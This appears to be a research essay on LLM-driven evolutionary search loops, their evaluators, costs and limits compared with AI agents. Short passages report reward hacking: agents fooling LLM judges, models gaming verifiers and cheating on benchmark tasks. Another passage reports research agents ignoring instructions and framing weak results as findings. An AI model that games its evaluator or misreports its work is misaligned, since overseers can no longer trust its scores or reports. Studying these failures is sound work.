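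Even within one science, only some problems can be scored automatically. *Beyond AI as Assistants* (Xu and Borrett, 2026) presents two systems for cosmology. One is a search loop that writes programs to spot unusual maps of how matter bends light. The maps come from simulations with known settings, so a program can score the answers. The other is a team of agents for open-ended analysis of real telescope data. The agents found patterns that could be read as a reason to discard the finer detail in the data, but the telescope team's far more thorough analysis supports using much of that detail. Experts were needed to see this problem, which no existing score would have revealed.

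A search loop can still help laboratory science by improving the software that supports it. *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) suggests using AlphaEvolve to improve the molecular simulations that drug companies run. Better simulations may give laboratories better candidates to test, but the laboratory tests and clinical trials take as long as before.

### Estimates of the checkable share

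No one seems to have directly estimated how much research or economic work a search loop could score. The closest estimate is in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026), which used a language model to rate 17,951 tasks from a US government database of occupations, to find which ones developers could teach to AI by reinforcement learning. Like a search loop, reinforcement learning needs an automatic score.

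The model classified 43.9% of the tasks as physical and rated the rest from 1 to 10 on several measures, including how objectively someone could verify the result. The average score on that measure was 5.2, and at most a quarter of the non-physical tasks scored above 7. If a score above 7 counts as easy to check, at most about 14% of all tasks qualify.

This figure is rough. Two other language models ranked occupations almost identically, but nobody compared the ratings with actual attempts to build evaluators. The ratings also assume methods that may arrive within five years, including better AI judges, so the share that can be scored automatically today is probably smaller.

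A task that is easy to check may also leave no room for search to improve the result. The three most suitable occupations were data entry, proofreading and payroll, and once a payroll is correct, there is no better version to find. Among mostly digital jobs, physicists, biochemists and medical scientists were in the group where language models save time but developers would struggle to set up training. This weakens the hope that search loops could deliver the largest benefits of advanced AI, because many of those benefits would come from science.

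However, a small share of tasks can produce a larger share of the value. Scheduling computing jobs is a tiny part of what Google's employees do, yet one better formula for it recovered 0.7% of the company's computing capacity.

### Substitutes for a direct test

When a direct test is too slow or impossible, people can use a substitute, most commonly a simulator. Simulated tests are much easier to run, but the search may find solutions that score well only because of the simulator's errors. Cheng and colleagues note that the detail a simulator needs depends on the solutions the search might try, which nobody knows in advance. The test cases also have to vary. When Cheng and colleagues scored cloud-computing policies on only one pattern of machine availability, the resulting policy did worse on others.

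A cascade reduces this risk by using quick tests first and accurate ones later. Suppose a one-second check reduces 10,000 candidates to 100, a one-hour simulation reduces those to 20, and the laboratory tests the last 20 together. With 100 machines, this takes about two weeks instead of 19 years. But if the simulator scores the best candidates too low, the laboratory never tests them.

A learned predictor estimates the result of a test from past data, and it can even predict human preferences. Google Cloud suggests showing an expert many pairs of outputs, recording which one the expert prefers, and fitting a simple statistical model to the choices. The model then scores new candidates instantly and always gives the same candidate the same score. That score can still be wrong, and rerunning the model won't average out the error as repeating a noisy test would. Search makes this problem worse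 because it produces candidates unlike any the expert saw, and the model is least reliable on those.

Scores during a search can overstate progress even when they come from real data. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. The probes improved less on the final tests than their progress during the search suggested. The researchers still recommend the method for safety problems that can be reduced to a number, but warn that building a good environment takes a lot of work.

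Language models can judge essays, designs and other work that no formula can score, which makes them the most flexible substitute and probably the least reliable. Google Cloud advises against using their ratings directly as the score, because they are slow, inconsistent and easy to exploit. *Gaia2* (2026) reports that an agent trained with an automatic check that included a language model learned to produce outputs that confused the model into approving them, until researchers added another check. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) also found that models trained against such judges learn to take advantage of their weaknesses.

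Combining a judge with fixed tests is safer. In *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), a fixed check determines whether an answer is correct, and a learned model adds finer distinctions. Vesper's reviewer is also limited. It can reject a candidate but not raise its score, so a candidate that fools it still has to earn its score from the evaluator.

Formal proof checkers are at the other extreme. They verify every step of a proof written in a precise logical language, so a persuasive but invalid argument fails. But a valid proof is no use if the formal statement differs from what the mathematician meant. A checker also accepts or rejects a whole proof, which gives a search little direction unless someone finds a way to credit partial progress. Search loops can still work with this kind of evaluator. Gideoni and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Tsoukalas and colleagues in which a very simple loop was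 competitive with AlphaEvolve at proving open theorems. Outside mathematics, a proof can guarantee that a program meets its specification, but not that the program is what the customer needs.

### How far agents escape the limit

Developers face much the same problem when they train agents by reinforcement learning, which needs a reward. *T1* (2026) trained an agent to complete tasks using a computer's command line. At first the agent earned a reward only for completing a task, and on many tasks it never succeeded, so it had almost nothing to learn from. *T1* then rewarded it for each requirement it met, the same remedy Google Cloud recommends for search loops. Ease of checking may also affect which jobs AI learns first. The economic model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) allows AI to collect training data faster on tasks that are easier to verify.

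Language models can supply some of the missing rewards, but the benefit varies. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), adding a model's assessment of the reasoning to the usual reward cut the training needed to reach a given accuracy on a mathematics test by only about 10%.

The tasks developers use for agents can also be gamed. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) asked three leading models to cheat on 1,860 command-line tasks without seeing the code that checked the answers. The models succeeded on 22% of the tasks, and on 53% of those in Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used test. Because the models were told to cheat, these figures measure how many tasks have flaws, not how often agents exploit them in normal use. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) found that reinforcement learning with automatic checks can teach a model to game them. A search loop that uses such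 a model may produce more candidates that exploit its evaluator.

Agents have an important advantage because they need a reward only during training, not every time someone uses them. A developer can train an agent on programming tasks with automatic tests, and a customer can then ask it for a market analysis that no program can score. The customer might spend two hours reviewing the report, whereas a search loop would need a judgment on each of its thousands of candidates.

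*GDPval* (2025) tests AI on work from 44 occupations. Its main measure is how experts compare the AI's work with a professional's, because automatic grading would be too complex. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* argues that benchmarks with quick automatic scoring are limited to tidy, self-contained tasks, unlike much real work.

People's capacity to check AI's work is also limited, and Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect it to become the main constraint on economic growth. An agent that needs one review per project still uses far less of that capacity than a search loop that needs thousands. The size of this advantage depends on whether the skills the agent learned on tasks with automatic scores carry over to tasks without them.

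## What search costs in computing power

Automatic scoring lets a search run without people, but somebody still pays for every candidate. The total cost is roughly

$$C = N(g + e) + H$$

where $N$ is the number of candidates, $g$ is what the language model charges to generate one, $e$ is the cost of evaluating one, and $H$ is the cost of the people who write and check the evaluator.

The largest part of the cost differs from field to field. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2026) reports the tokens and test time per candidate for ERA, a Google system that uses a fixed tree-search rule to improve scientific programs. The table shows the cost of 1,000 candidates, about the size of ERA's zebrafish search. Machine prices come from Google Cloud's *Agent Platform pricing*, for a four-core computer with a T4 graphics chip where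 the task needs one. The model prices, $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, are assumptions.

| Task | Time to test one candidate | Generating 1,000 | Evaluating 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting COVID-19 hospital admissions | 1.2 minutes | $53 | $4 |
| Combining single-cell datasets | 8 minutes (T4) | $74 | $83 |
| General time-series forecasting | 53 minutes | $125 | $194 |
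| Labelling aerial images | 16 minutes (T4) | $46 | $170 |
| Predicting a zebrafish's brain activity | 192 minutes (T4) | $114 | $1,989 |

Generating candidates uses most of the computing power when a test takes a minute or so, as it does for most mathematical constructions, but evaluating them uses most of it when each test trains a model. At list prices, the zebrafish search cost about $2,100, while training the best earlier model for that task once, which took 36 hours on 16 A100 chips, cost about $2,400. ERA's program beat that model at every forecast length except one step ahead, and it trains in under two hours on a single T4.

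The cost of human time can easily exceed both of the others. An expert paid $100 an hour who spends a week on the evaluator adds $4,000, more than any row in the table. ERA's forecasting tasks came with standard scores, but Aygün and colleagues write that open-ended problems need an expert to invent a score and revise it repeatedly. Even a simple score can need a lot of checking. When they used ERA to improve a standard numerical integration program, they had to check the test problems by hand, which limited the collection to 38 integrals.

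### How many candidates a search needs

For the three searches below, the reported $N$ runs from 150 to about two million, though the figures don't all count the same thing.

| System | Task | Reported number | What one unit is |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | Building a full-size admissible set | About 2,000,000 | A short function that ranks points |
| ShinkaEvolve | Packing 26 circles into a square | 150 | A complete program with its own optimizer |
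| The Little Scientist | Finding patterns in DNA | About 2,100 | An agent session averaging 106,000 tokens |

Mathematicians use objects called admissible sets to build large cap sets. Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that repeating their search for one would occupy 15 A100 chips and five servers for two days, use 250 to 500 kilowatt-hours of electricity, and cost $800 to $1,400, or less than a tenth of a cent per program.

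This estimate covers one run, whether or not it succeeds. It assumes StarCoder, a free model with 15 billion parameters, which did not find the full-size set in any of its five runs. Google's Codey model found it in two of five. If Codey cost the same to run, a success would cost $2,000 to $3,500 on average. The record cap set of 512 points was even harder to find, appearing in only 4 of 140 runs.

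ShinkaEvolve, from the company Sakana AI, uses far fewer evaluations. It beat AlphaEvolve's circle packing within 150 evaluations (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025, *ShinkaEvolve*). It discards proposals that closely resemble earlier programs before running them, and sends more requests to whichever model has recently produced the biggest improvements. Generating the rejected proposals still costs money. Each circle-packing candidate can also use far more computation than a FunSearch function, because the winning program tries many arrangements every time it runs.

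A search may test few candidates because each test takes a lot of computing power. In another task, Lange and colleagues evolved procedures for answering competition mathematics questions. They tested each of 75 candidates three times on 30 questions, with up to 10 model calls per question, so the evaluations alone could take 67,500 calls. When each test required training a small language model on two billion tokens, they stopped after 30 candidates. On ten programming contests they ran only 50 rounds, but they started from strong programs that an agent had already written and improved the scores by about 2.3%.

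The third system is an agent rather than a search loop. In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) had a model write a hypothesis, predict the score, change the code, test it and explain the result. The best program, DALE, finds recurring patterns in DNA. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, DALE averaged 0.842 across 132 datasets, compared with 0.803 for the standard tool, and ran 11 times faster.

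Smith contrasts 2,100 model calls with FunSearch's two million programs. The logs record 2,151 agent sessions, which used 229 million tokens and cost a few hundred dollars, plus $21 for a server. FunSearch's count is almost a thousand times larger, but the costs differ only by a small factor.

Most of that computation was also unnecessary. The first 1,588 sessions used 97.6 million tokens optimizing an artificial benchmark that tracked performance on real DNA too poorly to guide the search. A bad evaluator can therefore increase the computing a search uses as well as the human work. In the final phase, the best score came at about the 50th of 500 sessions, and the later sessions did not improve on it.

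Smith then tested which parts of the procedure helped. Seven of ten versions did no better than independent one-shot attempts by the same model. The full procedure did worse than blind sampling and used seven to eight times as many tokens. The best version gave the model only the problem, the interface and its last attempt. This fits the strong results Gideoni and colleagues got from simple sampling.

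Search did not necessarily become 13,000 times more efficient between FunSearch and ShinkaEvolve, because the newer systems had better models, easier starting points or larger candidates, and nobody has run all three systems on the same problem. It is more useful to know that many searches now cost a few hundred dollars or less.

### Training the model during the search

A search loop usually leaves its model unchanged, so whatever the model learns from one candidate has to reach the next through the prompt. ThetaEvolve and a newer system, TTT-Discover, update the model as they search. This adds a term to the cost:

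$$C = N(g + u + e) + H$$

where $u$ is the cost of training per candidate.

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) runs TTT-Discover on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. At each of 50 steps, the model writes 512 solutions, and then reinforcement learning adjusts a small set of added weights. A full run of 25,600 attempts costs about $500, or two cents per attempt.

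Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward, but a search only needs one excellent solution. TTT-Discover therefore maximizes

$$J = \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right]$$

where $R$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets how much the best attempts count. Compare a model that always earns 1 with one that earns 2 a tenth of the time and nothing otherwise. The first has the better average, 1 against 0.2. At $\beta = 5$, however, the first has $J = 5$ and the second about 7.7, so training favours the risky model. At $\beta = 1$ the order reverses, and TTT-Discover adjusts $\beta$ during the run.

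TTT-Discover lowered the bound on Erdős's overlap problem from AlphaEvolve's 0.380924 to 0.380876. It also wrote a GPU kernel that ran in 2,198 microseconds, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report every problem they tried, so the results are not just selected successes.

It is less clear that TTT-Discover's training was worth the extra computation. OpenEvolve was given the same 25,600 attempts, but its long prompts often left the model too little room to finish its reply. TTT-Discover was also compared with 25,600 independent attempts, which matched its number of samples but not the extra computation it used for training. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) raises this objection, and found that one or two training steps worked best on tasks where most attempts get an informative score, while more training made the model worse. That study used a simpler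 training method and only 320 attempts, so long training may still help on problems where good solutions are rare.

Some ways of learning during a search need less computing power. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) keeps the model's weights fixed and improves a written memory instead. With an 8-billion-parameter model on three tasks, this beat TTT-Discover's training method and cut computation by 83% to 85%. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) trains only a small model that suggests what to change, which avoids the computation needed to adapt the larger model that writes the programs.

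Whatever the method, the learning applies to one problem. A user with a second problem pays for another run.

### Falling prices help agents too

Open-source search loops are free to download, and model fees in the studies described earlier were about 50 cents to $200 per search. Google's announcement of AlphaEvolve's general release, Beyer (2026), *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*, gives no price. Mitchell (2026), *Google Cloud makes AlphaEvolve generally available*, reports that customers run the candidates in their own environment, so they also have to pay for testing. At Google Cloud's list prices, an hour of testing costs about $0.15 to $0.22 on a four-core machine and nearly $10 on an H100 chip, before the machine and management fee.

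Generation is quickly getting cheaper. In September 2026, Roodman and Bye of Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the price of a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Epoch AI's *how persistent is the inference cost burden* had earlier estimated 5- to 10-fold. The rate depends heavily on the benchmark. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites annual declines of 24.5-fold on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on another.

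A 13-fold fall would reduce the cost of the COVID-19 search in the first table from $57 to about $8. It would reduce the cost of the zebrafish search by only 5%, because nearly all of that cost is testing. Users may not end up spending less, because much of the recent progress on benchmarks came from running more expensive models, as Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues point out.

Agents benefit even more from cheaper models because they use more tokens, especially when they re-read a long conversation at every step. If each step adds $c$ tokens, then over $k$ steps the model reads

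$$c\,\frac{k(k+1)}{2}$$

tokens. With 2,000 tokens per step, 100 steps come to about 10 million. A loop that sends 100 separate prompts of 10,000 tokens needs only 1 million. Four agent sessions of 25 steps each, with restarts like those that Farahbakhsh and colleagues use, would need 2.6 million. Model providers charge less for text they have just processed, which narrows these gaps. Looking things up adds to the bill as well. Farahbakhsh and colleagues note that the agent in another system, Meta-Harness, reads a median of 82 files per round.

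Suppose a loop spends $10 on tokens and an agent spends $100, each with $5 of evaluation. The agent costs seven times as much. After a 13-fold fall in token prices, the totals are $5.77 and $12.69, so the agent costs little more than twice as much. A company that prefers the agent's results would hardly notice the difference of less than $7. Hardware growth also favors agents. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity overall.

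An agent can already be the cheaper option where tests are expensive, provided that it needs fewer of them. As an illustration, let a loop need 1,000 candidates at 5 cents each and an agent need 200 at $1 each. Their costs are equal when

$$1000(0.05 + e) = 200(1 + e)$$

which gives $e \approx \$0.19$. At the COVID-19 task's evaluation cost of 0.4 cents, the loop would cost $54 and the agent $201. At the zebrafish task's $1.99, the loop would cost about $2,040 and the agent about $600. The agent loses this advantage if it runs equally long tests of its own before it submits anything.

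Both approaches also depend on a trained base model. Its developer recovers the cost of training from all its customers, so switching from agents to loops would not remove that cost. But a loop's finished program runs without further model fees, while an agent that handles each decision itself incurs them every time.

### When a search pays for itself

Let $B$ be the yearly bill that a better program would reduce, $s$ the fraction it would save, $p$ the chance that the search finds it, and $L$ the number of years before something replaces it. The search pays on average if

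$$p\,s\,B\,L > C$$

The following example assumes a 25% chance of saving 1% for one year. It also assumes $4,000 for a week of an expert's time and $500 for computing, so $C$ is $4,500.

| Yearly bill | Expected saving | Expected gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| $400 million | $1,000,000 | $995,500 gain |
| $1.8 million | $4,500 | Break-even |
| $50,000 | $125 | $4,375 loss |

The largest bill, $400 million, is plausible. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year on computing and infrastructure, and $400 million is about 1% of that. A company with a bill that size could spend up to $1 million on the search and still break even, which is enough to test 1,000 candidates at almost $1,000 each.

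Cheaper models barely help the small user. If the $500 of computing fell 13-fold, the break-even bill would drop only from $1.8 million to about $1.6 million, because most of the cost is the expert's week of work. A ready-made evaluator would help much more. With one hour of human work at $100 and a $20 search, the break-even bill would fall to $48,000. A cloud provider could also run the search once and share the better program with thousands of small customers.

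But a small firm often has many unrelated jobs, each too small to justify building its own evaluator. An agent could reduce the work people have to do by writing the evaluators or doing the jobs directly. Agents appeal to these customers because they save labor, not because they save money on computing.

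## What trained agents can do beyond scored problems

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tests agents on the kind of varied, one-off jobs for which nobody would build an evaluator. It gives agents real projects that clients paid freelancers to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index was introduced. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

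An agent that usually fails can still save money. Suppose a professional charges $500 for a project, an agent's attempt costs $20, and reviewing that attempt takes $50 of the client's time. If the result isn't good enough, the client hires the professional. If the agent's success rate is $p$, the client saves $500p - 70$ dollars on average.

| Success rate | Average result per project |
|---|---|
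| 2.5% | $57.50 loss |
| 21% | $35 saving |
| 41.3% | $136.50 saving |

The break-even rate is 14%, so this client had no reason to use the best agent of 2025 but has a good reason to use Fable 5.2. This assumes that the client can spot a bad result in review and that a failed attempt does no damage. A search loop is rarely practical here because the evaluator would usually cost more than the project.

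### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon doesn't measure how long the agent itself runs.

To estimate the horizon, METR first works out how long each task takes a human expert, and then fits a logistic curve to each agent's results, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. One way to write such a curve is

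$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^b}$$

where $P(t)$ is the chance of completing a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the horizon, and $b$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At $t = h$ the chance is one half. If $b = 1$, the model reaches 80% only on tasks up to a quarter as long as its horizon.

The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, put it at up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Individual estimates can be very uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, pointed to the wide error range for Claude Opus 4.6.

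These horizons alone don't show that agents can do unscored work. Witkin stresses in *Against the METR graph* that every task in METR's original collection had an automatic score, and that few penalized mistakes or required careful use of a limited resource. The newer tasks behind the 27-hour figure also have checkable answers.

A search loop would still struggle with many of these tasks. Work that takes a person 27 hours often involves a long series of decisions and more code than fits in one reply. An agent can work through it piece by piece and needs a score only at the end, if at all.

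### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, uses internal data to estimate how often agents completed tasks without help. These figures come closer to everyday work because researchers wanted the tasks done. The last column below is a rough calculation. It places each group of tasks at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and draws METR's type of curve through the two points.

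| Month in 2026 | Tasks of 2–4 hours | Tasks of 4–8 hours | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | About 50 minutes |
| October | 46% | 35% | About 2.2 hours |

The October figure is about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours, and the growth since March corresponds to a doubling every five months rather than every 3.6 months. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the horizons at 80% success and finds a larger gap. He estimates that OpenAI's data imply a horizon 33 times shorter than extrapolations from METR's chart, and that Google's data imply one 41 times shorter. He thinks the gap arises because benchmarks have to be scored mechanically, so they are filled with clear-cut tasks and leave out the messiness of real work.

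One weakness of this comparison is that researchers choose which tasks to give the agents. The success rate understates progress if they give better agents harder work, and overstates it if they learn to pick tasks that agents are good at. OpenAI warned that a change in the choice of tasks may explain part of the increase, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026).

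Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. The figures below for technical questions and for training and evaluation environments come from a Russian account of the report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Work handed to agents | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
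| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

Agents are strongest here on work that search loops don't do, such as monitoring a training run or answering a colleague's question. They are weakest on serving code, where loops have found much faster kernels, although optimizing one kernel for speed is a narrower job than writing the system around it. The 29% matters for small customers who might hope an agent will write their evaluators, because building an environment to test a model is similar work and OpenAI's agents usually needed help with it.

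OpenAI's researchers still value their agents highly. When the company asked in two separate questions what they would trade to keep coding agents for three months, the median answers were 30% of their team's computing power and 40% of its staff. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer using a model from 2024.

People still supply most of the ideas. Researchers who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra credited every central idea to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them developed ideas in conversation with Codex, and one said that his main idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Agents rarely did high-level planning between January and August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). So far, OpenAI's agents mostly replace labour within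 projects that people direct, and people could still direct those projects under a study-only strategy, but without the agents' labour.

### Conjectures that no score could settle

In mathematics, search loops mostly find constructions and bounds, but in 2026 general models settled major conjectures. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

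The conjecture is about placing $n$ points in a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. Erdős took a square grid and scaled it so that an especially common distance became one unit. For large $n$, and ignoring constant factors, this gives about

$$n^{\,1+\frac{\ln 2}{\ln\ln n}}$$

pairs. The second term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, though extremely slowly. Erdős conjectured that nothing does essentially better. In other words, for any fixed $\delta > 0$, the number of pairs stays below $n^{1+\delta}$ once $n$ is large enough. To disprove this, someone has to show that for some fixed $\delta$, arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs exist at arbitrarily large sizes.

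A search loop could easily score arrangements by counting pairs, but no finite count can refute the conjecture, since it allows exceptions up to some unspecified size. The score could even lead the search away from the answer. Suppose a new construction achieves $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs. Ignoring constants again, it overtakes the grid only when

$$\ln n > 2^{1/\delta}$$

That takes a number of points with 445 digits for $\delta = 0.1$, and one with more than $10^{29}$ digits for $\delta = 0.01$. At any size a computer can test, the evaluator could rank the construction that refutes the conjecture lower than Erdős's earlier construction.

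FunSearch didn't have this problem with cap sets, because pairing every point of one cap set with every point of another produces a bigger cap set. The 512-point cap set in eight dimensions, which a computer can check, therefore guarantees a growth rate of at least $512^{1/8}$, or about 2.18 per dimension, as the number of dimensions increases without limit.

The same trick is much weaker for unit distances. Placing a copy of one arrangement at every point of another multiplies the numbers of points but only adds the average numbers of partners at unit distance. An arrangement of 100 points with 6 partners each would become 10,000 points with 12 partners each, then a million with 18. The average grows only logarithmically with the number of points, so Erdős's grid eventually has more partners per point.

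A loop might have reached the result if its candidates had been proofs instead of arrangements, with a proof checker as the evaluator. But without partial credit, such a loop amounts to repeated sampling. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, 10,000 attempts have about a 1% chance of producing a proof. If a better model raises the chance per attempt to one in a thousand, 10,000 attempts will almost certainly produce one. Success then depends almost entirely on whether the base model can find the argument, and the evolutionary part of the loop adds little.

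A program's score can show even less about the Unique Games Conjecture. OpenAI released an AI proof of the conjecture in October 2026, with a formal version for the proof checker Lean. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly improving on standard approximation methods is NP-hard. This roughly means that a fast algorithm for doing so would also yield fast algorithms for thousands of other problems that have no known fast algorithm.

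One such problem is to split a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A known fast method guarantees about 87.8% of the best possible number. A search loop could look for a method with a better guarantee, but failing to find one would not prove the conjecture, which covers every possible algorithm. Proving it required an idea rather than a search. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, thinks the proof introduces a completely new construction.

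The theorem also gives people who run search loops a reason not to spend money looking for a fast method with a better guarantee for this problem. A loop may still find programs that do better on the networks a company actually has.

### General models that do not act

A study-only strategy can use a model that writes proofs if people check each proof and choose what to do with it. This is close to Karnofsky's tool AI, and it avoids incidents in which an agent breaks into an outside system.

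It also needs few human judgments. For its submissions to First Proof, a mathematics challenge, OpenAI passed drafts back and forth between the model that wrote them and ChatGPT, which helped with verification and style. For some problems, people then picked the best of a few attempts.

The same approach works for a market analysis, a chip design or a plan for an experiment. Search loops therefore compete with general models that aren't allowed to act, as well as with deployed agents. A company that refuses to deploy agents out of caution could give most of its questions to a general model and keep search loops for the few problems with a reliable score where small improvements are valuable.

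That may weaken the case for search loops, but it strengthens the case for studying AI instead of deploying it. People want agents partly for knowledge, and a system that only writes can supply some of that, though it can't do work such as the monitoring that OpenAI's agents do all day.

Using a model without letting it act has its own safety problem, because a capable model may write something persuasive but wrong, and people have to catch the error. Formal verification helps where it is available. Google DeepMind's quantum-algorithm work of November 2026 combined it with teams of agents. In such a setup, agents can divide up a problem and build only on steps the checker has accepted, and people can concentrate on whether the formal statement means what they intended.

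Quantum algorithms are a good subject for this because testing them on ordinary computers soon becomes impossible as the number of quantum bits grows. A full simulation of 50 quantum bits must track about $10^{15}$ numbers, and each further bit doubles that. A search loop could therefore test candidates only on small cases, whereas a proof can cover every size. The agents do act while they work, but they need only a closed workspace, and their output can be just a theorem and its proof.

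### Where agents still fail

Most of this success comes from work with a clear test of correctness. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between what AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Epoch AI similarly found in its own data that progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and use them for reinforcement learning. Progress on other kinds of work may therefore not have accelerated as much.

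Kapoor and Narayanan also helped run the most direct test, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The team took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 for model fees, further credit for graphics chips, and access to the web. The original authors, who had spent months on the same question, then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

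The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions much like the authors' own, then abandoned them after tests on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They also consulted AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers and never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

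Some of these failures come from poor control of the project. Both agents finished after using less than half of their model budget and ignored instructions about how long to explore and how long the paper could be. A fixed search controller would have used the budget and kept to the schedule, but it would have had nothing to optimize, because no program can score whether a paper answers its question.

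The study was small, and its reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced nearly all the failures, so they weren't limited to one model. Both models are now out of date, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer ones.

METR has added tasks that require judgment, and models do badly on some of them. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks.

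The Remote Labor Index is the best evidence against a fixed barrier. Its projects require finished work comparable to a professional's, yet the best score rose about 16-fold in just over a year. Freelance work likely differs from research in that the client says what the result should be, whereas a researcher has to work out what would count as an answer. Agents seem to be catching up quickly on work that people can specify and judge, even if no program can score it, but they are further behind on work where somebody first has to decide what is worth doing.

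The cosmology agents that Xu and Borrett describe received public telescope data but no objective. Members of the telescope team had to point out that the first version of the paper framed the agents' result badly.

One response is to have agents turn an open-ended question into a scored one. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Sakana AI that starts from a short research brief. One agent designs an experiment, and another writes the initial program and the evaluator. A further check makes sure the search and the final test use separate data. The system then runs agents in parallel to search for better programs and uses the evaluator's score to decide which to keep. Later stages test why the winning program works and write the paper.

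Without human help, the system produced an optimization method that matched or beat CMA-ES, a standard method, on five of seven unseen control tasks. A conference also accepted a paper that people wrote with an earlier version of the system. The examples all come from computational research, where an evaluator is relatively easy to build. Even there, scored search has become one stage of a process that agents run from start to finish. People could do the other stages themselves, as they do with AlphaEvolve, but that would take the weeks of work that the agents save.

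Kapoor and colleagues also expect the pace of change to depend more on people and organizations than on AI's capabilities. In medicine, they ask whether simulations could speed up drug testing, instead of treating slow clinical trials as a fixed limit. Simulations accurate enough to do this would help agents. They would also give search loops a quick test that gives reliable information about patients, which those loops have lacked in medicine.

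## What people can learn from the programs that search finds

A study-only strategy works only if people learn something new, and a high score doesn't guarantee that. A search can yield a working program, a program that people can read, or an idea that they can reuse elsewhere. Google's formula for placing computing jobs provided all three. It saves capacity and fits on one line. Its idea is to use up two resources at the same rate, which a shipping company could apply to the weight and volume of its loads.

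A program can be easy to read, perform well or teach people something without doing all three. A short program may depend on a threshold of 0.37 that nobody can explain, so people can read it and still learn little. Another program may perform worse than the best human method but contain an idea that leads to a better method.

### What changes during a search

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, studied how programs improve during a search, not just their final scores. They recorded 121 runs of 100 rounds each, using four search loops (OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve, EvoX and GEPA) on six mathematical tasks and ten AtCoder contests. The runs produced 10,672 different programs. A language model compared each program with its parent and gave the change one or more of nine labels.

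| Label | What the change does |
|---|---|
| Hyperparameter tuning | Alters only numbers or settings |
| Local refinement | Adjusts details within an existing routine |
| Architectural change | Replaces a core part with a different approach |
| Composition | Adds a new component alongside the existing ones |
| Efficiency | Gets the same results with less computation |
| Bug fix | Corrects a defect |
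| Pruning | Removes a component |
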